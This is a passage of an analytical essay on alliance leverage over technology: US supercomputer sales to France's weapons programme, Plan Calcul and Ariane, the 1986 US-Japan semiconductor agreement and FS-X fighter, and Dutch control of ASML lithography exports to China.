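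IBM then complained. In 1974, it had asked the American government whether to pursue French interest in an IBM computer for weapons work, and the government had advised against it. Now IBM learned that CDC had an order for the same purpose. IBM's vice-chairman confronted Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, and the company asked for equal treatment of all American manufacturers. The complaint made it hard for Kissinger to arrange a quiet exception for one company, although IBM was not asking Washington to refuse France.

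President Giscard d'Estaing brought up the computer with President Ford and Kissinger on 1 August 1975. Kissinger mentioned opposition from officials and Congress, but he and Ford suggested that a sale might be possible "in conjunction with a foreign policy success", according to an editors' note to the *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to President Ford*.

Around September, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt gave Kissinger three options. Ford could end the embargo on advanced computers for French weapons work, but this would be a major policy change with no obvious justification. He could make an exception for the CDC sale, but IBM would protest loudly. Or he could approve one large computer and let the French choose the manufacturer, which the aides recommended. Kissinger refused to put their proposal to the president.

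Kissinger may have thought the moment was wrong, but the delay also fitted his approach. In February 1975, he had told Defense Secretary James Schlesinger that they should "dribble this out so we look forthcoming but maintain control and leverage". The State Department's *France, 1973–1976* records the remark, which concerned nuclear cooperation as a whole. In March 1974, after France took an independent line at an energy conference, the Pentagon had planned to freeze or slow its help. France therefore had reason to doubt promises of nuclear help, even from friendly Americans. On 24 November, a French official named Conze was still asking about the computer, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

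### Trying to trade it for nuclear restraint

Some American officials wanted France to sign the test ban treaty in return for the computer. Others wanted it to be more careful about nuclear exports, especially of reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel and so can help a country make bombs. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought France was extremely unlikely to sign a treaty in exchange for one computer. They considered a deal on exports more feasible but doubted that the sale gave Washington enough leverage for that either.

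France's response to a separate American request supported their doubts. In March 1976, Kissinger wrote to the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, about a planned sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan. Sauvagnargues replied that he saw no reason not to sign the agreements that week and called the American campaign against French nuclear exports "tendentious".

A bargain over a jet engine had gone better. In June 1973, Nixon approved a licence for General Electric to develop the CFM56 with the French company SNECMA, using technology from the B-1 bomber's engine. France had to protect the technology and agree not to seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. These conditions were closely related to the product, and General Electric wanted the partnership for commercial reasons. Under the computer deal, by contrast, France would have had to give up valuable exports and a policy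 it defended on principle in return for one machine.

On 15 May 1976, Kissinger finally argued for an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He wrote that France's weapons programme was already so advanced that it was hard to see what a refusal would achieve. It would offend the French and might reverse their recent moves towards military cooperation and underground testing. If refused, France would either go without the computer or try to combine several less powerful American machines it already had. A refusal would not stop France from improving its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat".

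Kissinger wanted Ford to approve the sale in principle but tell the French only after satisfactory talks during Giscard's state visit, which began two days later. He hoped this would encourage France to accept tighter rules on reprocessing plants. IBM would hear that the policy had not changed but that Washington would now consider French applications case by case. IBM could then compete for the order if the French had not settled on CDC.

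On 17 May, in their first conversation of the visit, Ford told Giscard that there was still an "internal problem with IBM" over the computer, "but I have made the decision". The context leaves little doubt that he meant yes, although no licence or delivery date appears in the State Department record of the conversation. The two presidents had only touched on nuclear exports and had agreed to discuss them the next day. Giscard had said that he did not yet want France to discriminate against other countries. So Ford approved the computer before getting the commitment Kissinger had hoped to exchange for it.

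The subject was still open in December, when Kissinger discussed non-proliferation with Sauvagnargues's successor, according to the State Department. That month, France announced that it would stop exporting reprocessing plants, and in 1978 it backed out of the Pakistani contract. Kissinger had wanted changes like these, but Washington had pressed for them in several other ways, so there is little basis for attributing them to the computer.

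### Whether French progress made refusal pointless

Good evidence supports Kissinger's main argument. France exploded its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, at a time when its weapons division could not buy the newest American computers. The CEA did have an older American machine, an IBM Stretch from 1963, so France had some American computing. But China went from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb in less than three years without buying any American computers, while France took more than eight. Computers helped, but something else probably held France back more.

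Even so, the United States could still have slowed France down in 1976 by refusing it the 7600. NSAM 294 was meant to prevent help that affected the French programme's timing, quality or cost, so a refusal could serve the policy without stopping the programme. France had recently moved its tests underground, and Kissinger expected the 7600 to be particularly useful for designing warheads and testing them there. In 1973, John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, had called France's the "worst nuclear program in the world". The Wilson Center points out that former officials later interviewed by the political scientist Richard Ullman thought it highly sophisticated. If Foster was closer to the truth, a faster computer could have made a considerable difference.

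American aims had changed more than the computer's value had. France already had the atomic bomb when Johnson's government issued NSAM 294, and it had had the hydrogen bomb for nearly eight years when Ford approved the 7600. The restrictions began to loosen after Nixon decided that French nuclear forces were useful against the Soviet Union. Given that view, the White House might have approved the sale even if French scientists had made less progress, though their progress made the decision easier to defend.

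The computer's age may also have helped. The 7600 was about seven years old when Ford gave his approval, and Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, received the first Cray-1, a much faster machine, in 1976. An ally that waits for a supplier to relax its controls may get the product only after the supplier's own laboratories have something better.

In the bargaining model, Washington's fallback in 1964, s, included a weaker French nuclear force. As France built better weapons on its own, refusing to sell it computers did less to hold that force back, so s fell. An ally's progress can therefore help it in two ways, by improving its own fallback and by giving the supplier less reason to refuse. The second gain arises only when the supplier wants to keep the ally from acquiring a capability. If Washington mainly wanted to avoid being seen as a collaborator, which was also grounds for refusal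 under NSAM 294, French progress would not have lowered s.

### Plan Calcul

While France was asking for American computers, it also tried to build its own. The American refusal to supply its weapons laboratory strengthened the case for doing so, but France had other reasons. Its leading computer maker, Machines Bull, was in financial trouble, and General Electric had offered to invest. De Gaulle's government first opposed the deal and looked for French investors instead. It gave way later in 1964, and General Electric took control of about half of Bull's computer business. The deal and the refusal came within a couple of years of each other.

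Ministers approved Plan Calcul, a programme for a national computer industry, in July 1966. Later that year, they set up an office to run it and merged two smaller French companies into the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). The office's first head was Robert Galley, a CEA engineer who, as defence minister in 1973, asked Kissinger for help with French warheads. The state gave CII several hundred million francs over its first five years and steered public orders towards it.

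Mounier-Kuhn describes the plan's aim as a mid-range line for business use, with only vague ideas for a large machine called the P4. The plan was not designed to replace the computers that Washington had refused to sell. The Iris 80, the CII model below the P4, was roughly equal to a mid-range IBM System/360. Aiming for the mid-range made commercial sense, since thousands of businesses might buy a medium-sized computer and only a few laboratories needed a giant one. But it meant that even a successful CII would have left the weapons designers dependent on the United States.

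CII itself relied on American technology. One of its first products was a computer it built under licence from Scientific Data Systems, a Californian company. The licence let CII get a product to customers quickly, and its engineers developed later models from that computer, but France still depended on American know-how. European companies that built General Electric turbines under licence discovered in 1982 that they had a similar dependence.

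The government had wanted CII to become an ordinary industrial company. According to *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the archives of the programme of the same name, the government hoped to avoid an "arsenal system", in which the state runs an industry for its own needs, but became CII's source of funding, entrepreneur and customer. Guaranteed public orders, which some people now propose for European AI, kept CII in business but gave it less reason to make computers that private customers would choose.

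Those customers had good reasons to stay with IBM. IBM had spent about $5 billion developing the System/360 and could spread the cost over customers around the world, while CII sold mostly in France. CII's machines did not run IBM software, so a company that switched also had to rewrite programs and retrain staff. The refusal that worried the government had never affected a bank or a car factory, so these customers thought the chance of a cut-off was close to zero and had little reason to pay more for a second source. The country might benefit from having one, but only the government was willing to pay for it.

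French leaders recognised that CII was too small on its own. In 1973, CII joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in Unidata, which was to offer a common range of computers. This was a reasonable way to gain scale, but the partners had different interests. The Compagnie Générale d'Électricité, one of CII's main French shareholders, did not want Siemens, its competitor in other markets, to lead a European computer group.

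In May 1975, Giscard's government decided to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, the successor to General Electric's French computer business. Unidata soon collapsed, and Siemens later turned to Fujitsu of Japan for large computers. The merged company, CII-Honeywell-Bull, began operating in 1976. French shareholders held 53% and Honeywell held 47%. France had regained a majority in Bull's business, but it again depended on an American partner for much of its technology. IBM still supplied more than half of the French market.

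Plan Calcul had some useful results, including trained engineers and a research institute now called Inria, but it does not seem to have improved France's bargaining position on the weapons computer. When Kissinger considered what France might do without the 7600, he mentioned its other American computers but no French ones.

### Why Ariane did better

France had more success with rockets. In 1967, it agreed with West Germany to build two experimental communications satellites, called Symphonie. The two countries planned to launch them on Europa, a European rocket, but it failed repeatedly and European governments abandoned it in 1973. France and West Germany then had to ask the United States to launch the satellites. Washington agreed on condition that Symphonie remain experimental and not compete commercially with Intelsat, an international satellite organisation in which the United States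 had the largest role. American rockets launched the satellites in December 1974 and August 1975.

French officials have often cited these conditions as the reason for Ariane, although France had wanted a European launcher well before then. European ministers approved Ariane in July 1973, and it first flew in December 1979.

Ariane had clearer leadership than either Europa or Unidata. Britain, France and West Germany had each built a stage of Europa, with no strong central management to make the stages work together. For Ariane, France paid more than 60% of the development cost and its space agency, CNES, managed the project. Other countries got contracts for their companies but could not easily impose conflicting demands on the design.

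The launch market was also easier to enter than the computer market. A satellite operator bought one launch at a time and could use a new rocket for the next satellite without replacing what it already owned. Computer customers could not change suppliers so easily. Rockets improved more slowly than computers, too. A launcher that met customers' needs in 1980 could still do so several years later with modest improvements, whereas CII had to match a new generation of IBM machines every few years.

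Ariane benefited from American mistakes as well. NASA expected the reusable space shuttle to replace most ordinary rockets, so the United States neglected those rockets. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, President Reagan largely withdrew the shuttle from commercial launches, and American companies needed time to restart production of older rockets. Arianespace, the company that sold Ariane launches, won about half of the world's commercial launch market. Without the shuttle's problems, Ariane would still have given European governments a way to launch their own satellites, but it would probably have had far fewer paying customers and needed larger subsidies.

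## Whether strength in chips protected Japan

By 1986, Japanese companies made about three-quarters of the world's supply of the main type of memory chip, and American computer makers could not easily do without them. Japan still gave way to Washington on chip prices, foreign chip sales in Japan and the design of a new fighter aircraft. It relied on the United States for defence and sold more there than in any other country, so Washington could put pressure on it without giving up Japanese chips.

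### How Japan overtook the United States

The dispute centred on DRAMs (dynamic random-access memories), which hold the data a computer is working on. DRAMs of the same capacity from different makers are almost interchangeable, and a new generation with four times the capacity arrived about every three years. A company that had too few factories when demand for a new generation surged could lose most of its sales within months.

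In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin (1996) attributes Japan's rise largely to investment. From 1978 to 1985, Japanese chipmakers spent about 28% of their sales on factories and equipment, while American firms spent 16%. The Japanese firms were mostly large electronics groups with close ties to banks, so they could keep building during a slump. When demand surged in the late 1970s, American firms had too little capacity, and Japanese newcomers took 40% of the market for 16K DRAMs by 1979. The pattern repeated in the next recession, and by the end of 1981 Japanese firms had 70% of the market for 64K chips. The Japanese government also funded a joint research programme, but Irwin considers its support modest.

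The table combines Irwin's estimates with figures for 1980 from a Senate Finance Committee hearing and for 1989 from the Heritage Foundation. The sources may measure the market slightly differently, but the overall change is too large for that to matter.

| Year | US share, all chips | Japanese share, all chips | US share, DRAMs | Japanese share, DRAMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | – | – | 70% | under 30% |
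| 1980 | 57% | 27% | – | – |
| Mid-1985 | 45% | 45% | – | – |
| 1986 | – | – | 20% | 75% |
| 1989 | 35% | 51% | – | – |

A collapse in prices drove most American firms out of DRAMs. Between early 1984 and the middle of 1985, the price of a 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. Intel, Motorola and others stopped making them, leaving Texas Instruments and the much smaller Micron as the only American firms still selling DRAMs to other companies. IBM and AT&T continued to make them for their own products. Japanese competition was only part of the problem, since weak demand caused about three-quarters of the fall in American chip companies' revenue in 1985. Japanese firms lost money too.

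### The 1986 agreement

American chipmakers complained that Japan's market was closed to them and that Japanese firms were dumping chips abroad. In June 1985, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) filed a petition under Section 301, which allows the US government to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The SIA pointed out that American firms had 55% of the European market but only 11% of the Japanese one. Japan had removed most of its formal barriers in 1975, so the SIA instead blamed government encouragement and large Japanese companies' habit of buying from each other.

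Dumping usually means selling abroad for less than at home, but in these cases the US Commerce Department compared Japanese prices with its own estimates of production cost plus a profit. Micron brought a case over 64K DRAMs, and Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor brought one over EPROMs, another type of memory chip. In December 1985, the department, unusually, opened a case itself, over DRAMs of 256K and above. The preliminary duties ranged from about 20% to 109% on these DRAMs and from 22% to 188% on EPROMs. These duties are weak evidence of unfair pricing. The one Japanese company that supplied verifiable profit data on 64K chips had earned more than the 8% margin that US law required officials to assume.

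The alliance had protected Japan in the 1982 talks, when the State Department and the National Security Council barred American negotiators from even hinting at retaliation, in case it damaged relations. By 1985, the American trade deficit had grown and Congress was threatening to pass its own trade law. Secretary of State George Shultz was impressed by the SIA's charts of low American sales in Japan, and his department began defending Tokyo less firmly. In May 1986, the House of Representatives voted 408–5 for action if the talks failed. An American negotiator then told the Japanese, apparently as a bluff, that the cabinet was ready to retaliate.

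Japan accepted most of the American demands on 30 July, the day before the deadline, and the two governments signed the agreement in September. Every quarter, the Commerce Department would give each Japanese company a minimum price for its sales to the United States, based on that company's costs. Japan also agreed to monitor the prices of its companies' exports to other countries. The SIA had insisted on this because cheap chips in Asia and Europe would have hurt American chipmakers' sales there and given foreign computer makers an advantage.

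The most disputed promise was in a secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, and considered that "this can be realized". It also said that the result would depend on competition and on the efforts of sellers, buyers and both governments. Washington treated the letter as a commitment, while Japan denied guaranteeing anything. Reagan (1986), *Memorandum on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement*, suspended the Section 301 case only for as long as Japan met its commitments, so the threat of retaliation remained.

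### The tariffs of 1987

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, now had to get companies to raise their prices without the legal power to compel them. It urged them to produce less and could delay export licences for those that refused, but at first many got around its guidance. Texas Instruments' Japanese subsidiary was reportedly among the least cooperative. Chips remained cheap in other Asian markets, and there were stories of smugglers driving them into the United States from Canada and Mexico. In March 1987, the CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese firm Oki Electric into offering chips in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators.

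The foreign share of Japan's market had also barely moved, from 8.5% just before the agreement to 9.0% in early 1987. On 17 April, President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods, the first such American retaliation against Japan since the Second World War. In a statement published by The American Presidency Project, he blamed Japan for failing to stop dumping in other countries and to improve access to its market. The administration attributed $135 million of the total to dumping and $165 million to market access.

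The tariffs covered laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools, but not memory chips. Officials chose products that the big Japanese chip companies made but Americans could mostly buy from other suppliers, though laptops were the main exception. Japan's strength in chips may therefore have protected its chip exports. But NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Matsushita also sold many products that were easy to replace, so Washington could hurt these companies without creating a shortage for the American computer industry.

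Japanese companies followed MITI's instructions more closely after the tariffs, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased that the tariffs had proved them right. Washington removed the tariffs imposed over dumping by November 1987 but kept the other $165 million until 1991. Some relief came from the European Community, which complained that Japan's monitoring raised prices for European buyers. In 1988 a GATT panel found that the monitoring of exports to third countries broke trade rules, and Japan said it would stop.

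### How Japan reached 20 percent

The two governments disagreed about how close Japan was to the target. Before the 1991 renewal, Tech Monitor reported that Japan put the foreign share at 19% and the United States put it at 13%. Japan counted the chips that IBM shipped to its own Japanese subsidiary, while the United States excluded such transfers within a company. Both methods were defensible, since IBM's chips were foreign but no Japanese company had decided to buy them.

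In June 1991, the governments agreed on a new five-year deal, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that it would take effect on 1 August. The deal removed the minimum prices, which American computer makers had come to hate, and Washington lifted its remaining tariffs. In exchange, Japan agreed to include the 20% figure from the secret letter in the agreement itself, with a new deadline at the end of 1992. The text described the figure as neither a guarantee nor a ceiling nor a floor, so both sides could keep their interpretations.

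To most people's surprise, the foreign share reached 20.2% in the last quarter of 1992. MITI had surveyed companies' purchasing plans and pressed them to buy more, while American firms had expanded their presence in Japan. A weak Japanese economy also helped. Irwin finds little support for the idea that Japanese demand had simply shifted towards products that American firms made better. Tech Monitor reported that the Japanese side privately accepted that the share would have been lower without the agreement. But the share fell to nearly 18% in mid-1993, and Washington asked for emergency talks.

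### Who gained from higher prices

The agreement made memory chips more expensive for American buyers. The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, when it would normally have been falling. Surging demand for computers also pushed prices up, but MITI's production cuts and chipmakers' resulting caution about building new factories made the shortage worse. Prices later stayed well above the official minimums, and some economists suspect that Japanese companies had learned from the controls to restrain output together.

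Most of the profit from the price floor went to Japan. Baldwin (1994) concluded in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the floor harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones. It guaranteed unusually high profits to memory makers, about 90% of which were Japanese by his count. It also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their foreign competitors could. Market analysts estimated that Japanese firms made $1.2 billion in profit on the newer one-megabit DRAMs in 1988.

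Texas Instruments and Micron did well too. DRAMs provided as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales rose sixfold in two years. But the American firms that had left the market did not return. Several tried to set up a joint producer, U.S. Memories, which collapsed in January 1990 because Apple, Sun and other large buyers would not commit to buying its chips. Irwin cites a rough estimate that the agreement saved about 2,300 American chip jobs and cost American buyers $1.2 billion.

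Higher prices also helped Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai of South Korea, which were entering the market and did not have to follow the minimum prices. According to the encyclopedia article *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, Korea's share of the DRAM market rose from 5% in 1987 to 40% in 2001, while Japan's fell from 75% to 20%. The article attributes this to the anti-dumping measures, but they can explain only part of it, because the price floors ended in 1991 and Korean firms kept investing heavily during the following decade, when Japan's economy was weak. Micron also brought an American dumping case against Korean chipmakers in 1992, though the final duties were only between about 1% and 7%.

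The agreement brought Japan high profits for a few years but also sped up the growth of its main rivals. Those profits were small compensation if they helped create a second source for Japan's American customers.

### A fighter based on the F-16

The chip dispute also weakened Japan's position on the FS-X, a fighter it wanted to develop itself. In 1985, the Japanese defence agency's research institute said Japan could design everything except the engine for about $1 billion. The Pentagon preferred a modified American aircraft because it wanted the two countries' forces to use compatible equipment and thought a new design would waste money. *Troubled Partnership* (Lorell, 1995), a history for the research organisation RAND, reports that American officials also feared that an independent arms industry could support a more independent Japanese security policy.

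Both governments had tried to keep trade and defence apart, but the chip tariffs came less than a week after a Pentagon team arrived in Tokyo to discuss the fighter. When Japan sent an envoy to Washington to calm the trade dispute, Senate leaders reportedly advised him that buying an American aircraft would show goodwill. The scandal over Toshiba's illegal sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union then broke. In August 1987, Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone indicated that Japan would probably accept the American proposal and said the country should give the highest priority to stable security ties. In October, Japan chose the F-16 as the basis for the fighter.

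Under the agreement of November 1988, Japan would pay for the development and lead it, and American companies would get 40% of the work. The United States would receive, free of charge, any improvements based on its own technology. Many members of Congress still thought the deal gave too much to a commercial rival, so in 1989 the Bush administration reviewed it and tightened the terms.

The most important restriction concerned the software that constantly adjusts the F-16's control surfaces to keep it stable; the aircraft would be unsafe without it. Washington refused to release the source code, the human-readable version that engineers need to understand or change the software. As the General Accounting Office (GAO) explained in *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1990), General Dynamics could write the software for Japan in the United States and deliver a version that only the computer could read.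 A few Japanese engineers could watch the work. The United States had not given this source code to any other country either.

Japan decided to write its own software. American officials worried that it lacked the experience. In 1993 the US Air Force offered to test the Japanese software on its own aircraft, but Japan reportedly said it did not need the help. Because Japan worked alone, the United States knew little about its progress, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995).

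Besides the software, Japanese companies developed a radar with an electronically steered beam, the main mission computer, the navigation and electronic warfare systems, and a new composite wing 25% larger than the F-16's. They supplied more than half of the main items in the prototypes. Lorell calls the result a virtually new Japanese fighter broadly based on the F-16. The first prototype flew in 1995, about two years late, and the Japanese cabinet approved production of 130 aircraft, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft*.

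Japan's engineers had wanted a domestic fighter from the start, but Washington's refusal removed the easiest alternative to developing one essential part themselves. Lorell blames a divided American policy for encouraging Japan to develop more of its own technology. The Pentagon wanted to share enough F-16 technology to make a Japanese design unnecessary, while Congress and the Commerce Department restricted that technology.

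This independence was expensive and incomplete. The GAO estimated in 1990 that the FS-X would cost about twice as much as buying F-16s, and by 1992 the estimated development cost had risen by 70%. Early analyses suggested the Japanese systems were good but did not match the best American ones. The engine was still American, and Washington withheld the engine's design and manufacturing data during development. Even so, the GAO expected the programme to make Japan less dependent on American suppliers for future aircraft.

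### American fears of depending on Japan

While Japan was giving way on chips and the fighter, many Americans worried that their own country was becoming the dependent one. In February 1987, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a study of the armed forces' reliance on foreign chips. The board argued that American forces relied on superior technology, which increasingly depended on superior electronics and therefore on superior chips. Chipmakers stayed ahead by producing in huge volumes for commercial customers, and American firms were losing those customers. The board expected that the armed forces would soon have to get the most advanced chips from abroad, which it considered unacceptable.

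The argument about volume was sound. In the early 1960s, the armed forces bought about half of all American chips, but by 1981 their share was only 10%, too little for military orders alone to keep the industry ahead. The study was less conclusive about whether foreign suppliers would refuse to sell. Chip companies also had a financial interest in its conclusions. From 1988, the Pentagon gave $100 million a year to Sematech, a group of American firms working together on manufacturing methods.

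Fear of dependence also helped stop a takeover. In October 1986, the Japanese company Fujitsu agreed to buy most of Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneering Californian chipmaker. The US commerce and defence secretaries objected, partly because Fairchild supplied the armed forces and makers of powerful computers. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987, though the government never formally banned the sale. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a company with French roots, so foreign ownership alone cannot have been the problem. National Semiconductor, an American firm, bought Fairchild later that year. In 1988, Congress gave the president clear authority to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security.

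In 1991, the GAO investigated whether Japanese suppliers were keeping their best chipmaking equipment and parts from American firms. Some companies told it that Japanese suppliers had refused to sell them the latest products or had delivered them late. Either was a serious disadvantage, because a few months could decide who profited from a new generation of chips. But the evidence came largely from the buyers, who could rarely know the suppliers' reasons. When goods were scarce, Japanese suppliers often served their oldest customers first, and many of those were Japanese, so a delivery to an American firm could be late even if nobody had meant to weaken it.

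The politician Shintaro Ishihara thought Japan should openly use its strength in chips. In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), his book with Sony's chairman, Akio Morita, he argued that American nuclear missiles could not hit their targets accurately without advanced Japanese chips. He wrote that Japan could change the balance of military power by selling those chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. He cited the Defense Science Board's study as evidence. The book caused alarm in Washington, and Morita later kept his own essays out of the authorised English edition.

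Ishihara exaggerated what Japan could do to American missiles. Missiles need few chips compared with the computer industry, and IBM alone was thought to make nearly 25% more chips than NEC, its largest competitor, in the mid-1980s. The Pentagon could probably have found enough chips for its most important weapons, though perhaps not always the best ones. An embargo on memory chips would have hurt American computer makers far more.

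### Why Japan never cut off supply

The DRAM shortage of 1988 gave some idea of how much damage Japan could have done by withholding chips. American firms complained that Japanese suppliers were refusing to sell them enough DRAMs, and some hinted that this was revenge for the chip agreement. Irwin thinks it more likely that the suppliers were looking after long-standing customers and avoiding sales that might anger Washington. Japan had cut production because the United States had demanded higher prices. The Japanese government never used the shortage to demand anything in return.

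One possible reason is that Japanese companies were too divided. They competed fiercely, and MITI had struggled to make them obey even when disobedience risked American tariffs. These divisions explain Japan's weakness in 1986 better than its restraint in 1988. By then, MITI had shown that it could reduce exports and production across the industry. It might have failed to maintain a full embargo, since each firm would have wanted to sell at the resulting high prices, but it could have caused trouble for American buyers for a while.

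Other suppliers would have limited the damage from an embargo over time. Texas Instruments and Micron could have expanded, IBM could have sold some of the chips it made for itself, and the Korean firms were growing quickly. One company's DRAMs could easily replace another's once enough were available. These rivals made a long embargo unattractive, but because new factories took time to build, a short-term threat could still have had some value.

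Japan's exports were a stronger reason for caution. More than a third of them went to the United States in 1986, including cars and electronics that Americans could buy from other countries. The 1987 tariffs covered only $300 million of goods, a tiny part of that trade, and Washington could easily have added more. More tariffs would also have hurt the chip companies directly, since they sold televisions and computers in the United States. In the bargaining model, the United States could lower Japan's fallback by much more than Japan could lower the American one by withholding chips.

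Security probably mattered most for the kind of threat Ishihara had in mind. American forces, including the nuclear weapons he proposed to deprive of chips, protected Japan against the Soviet Union, so weakening them would have weakened Japan's own defence. The FS-X dispute showed that Japanese leaders would give up important industrial plans to protect the alliance, even without an American threat to withdraw troops. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, but it did so in support of American policy towards China.

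Japan did benefit from American dependence on its chips without making threats. After prices rose in 1988, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other computer makers formed a group to oppose the minimum prices. They persuaded the SIA to accept a joint position in 1990, and the new agreement in 1991 dropped the minimum prices. But the same companies did not mind the 20% target as long as its enforcement did not hurt them, and the target stayed in the agreement.

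## Whether ASML gives the Netherlands leverage

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but those machines contain essential American parts. ASML's monopoly has helped the Netherlands gain time, an exemption from one American rule and control over some export licences. Washington wanted to keep ASML's best machines out of China, and the Dutch still mostly agreed.

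### Why the dependence runs both ways

Lithography machines can print finer lines with light of a shorter wavelength. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon wafer to sharpen the image, so engineers call them immersion machines. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A powerful laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the EUV light.

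ASML relies on other companies for much of the technology in its machines. Two German firms supply key parts: Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser. The light source comes from San Diego, where ASML bought the American company Cymer in 2013. ASML owns the factory, but the US government can still control exports from it.

Nikon and Canon of Japan make DUV machines but gave up on EUV. ASML is therefore the only supplier of the EUV machines needed for cutting-edge AI chips, as CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* notes. China cannot easily replace even DUV machines, which use older technology. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* put the leading Chinese lithography company more than 15 years behind in DUV.

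If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines, TSMC could not expand its most advanced production and Nvidia would eventually run short of chips. If the United States withheld the light source made in San Diego, ASML could not finish its EUV machines for TSMC and Intel. Either step would do so much damage at home that neither threat is very believable.

The Dutch and American governments have mostly argued about ASML's sales to China, where the dependence is more one-sided. Blocking those sales takes no machines away from American chip companies. To hurt the United States in return, the Dutch would have to withhold machines from ASML's best customers.

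### The 2019 refusal and the 2023 understanding

In 2019, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The American ambassador confirmed the pressure in January 2020, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead.

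On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It had consulted its allies but acted alone at first. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because it wanted to show that it would not ask its allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

The policy could still have failed without Dutch and Japanese cooperation. American firms dominated several kinds of chipmaking equipment, such as tools for depositing and etching thin layers of material. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace these tools alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had not thought it worth spending billions to compete with the Americans, but they might have changed their minds once the Americans were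 shut out of China. This possibility gave the Netherlands something to bargain with besides ASML's existing machines.

In late January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal. The Dutch and Japanese would restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China and would not fill the gaps left by American suppliers. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because some details were still unsettled. The governments published nothing, probably to avoid Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that his country "won't just swallow this".

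Each country then wrote its own rules. The Dutch regulation of June 2023 relied on an EU provision that lets member states control additional goods for public security. Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* reports that from September, ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its NXT:2000 series and more advanced DUV immersion machines. Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 law.

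Japan avoided naming China in its export controls. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) reports that the controls were still controversial in Tokyo because some policymakers and business leaders feared provoking Beijing and losing Chinese customers. Japan later balked when Washington wanted to extend the controls to chemicals, a major Japanese export.

Chinese companies had almost a year to build up stocks between the American rules and the Dutch ones. The Dutch also let ASML ship some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023, though they partly revoked one licence shortly before then. The revocation affected only a few Chinese customers, and ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) predicted no material impact on its 2023 results.

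### How one chip can bring a European machine under US control

In October 2023, the United States began restricting two of ASML's mid-range immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, which the Dutch had chosen not to control. It cited the machines' American parts as its justification.

This restriction used the de minimis rule, which normally puts a foreign product going to China under US control only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. The foreign direct product rule concerns how a product was made, so it can apply even when none of the parts came from the United States.

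Suppose a Dutch company builds a lithography machine worth €60 million that contains a single controlled American chip worth €60. The chip is one millionth of the machine's value, so under the normal threshold the company doesn't need an American export licence. In October 2023, the US government lowered the threshold to 0% for certain lithography machines going to factories that make advanced chips, so the €60 chip is now enough to bring the whole machine under US export controls.

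The company could try to replace the American chip with one from Taiwan, much as European satellite makers designed out American components. If the machine had no other American parts, the 0% threshold would no longer apply to it. But in December 2024, Washington expanded the foreign direct product rule to cover chipmaking equipment containing any "U.S.-origin" chips, and it counted chips made with American machines as American. The Taiwanese factory almost certainly uses such machines, so the Dutch machine would come under US control again. CSIS concludes that effectively every chip in the world now counts as American.

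Both rules made exceptions for countries with their own controls. The 0% threshold did not apply if the exporting country had put the machine on its own control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, exempted exports from a list of countries whose controls Washington considered good enough, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. The hypothetical Dutch machine with the Taiwanese chip would therefore need only a Dutch licence, while an identical machine from South Korea would need an American one.

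### The Dutch take back some licensing

Members of the Dutch parliament asked what American control of the two mid-range machines meant for the country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled with separate licensing requirements in two countries. On 6 September 2024, the Dutch government added the machines to its own list. From then on, ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export them, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

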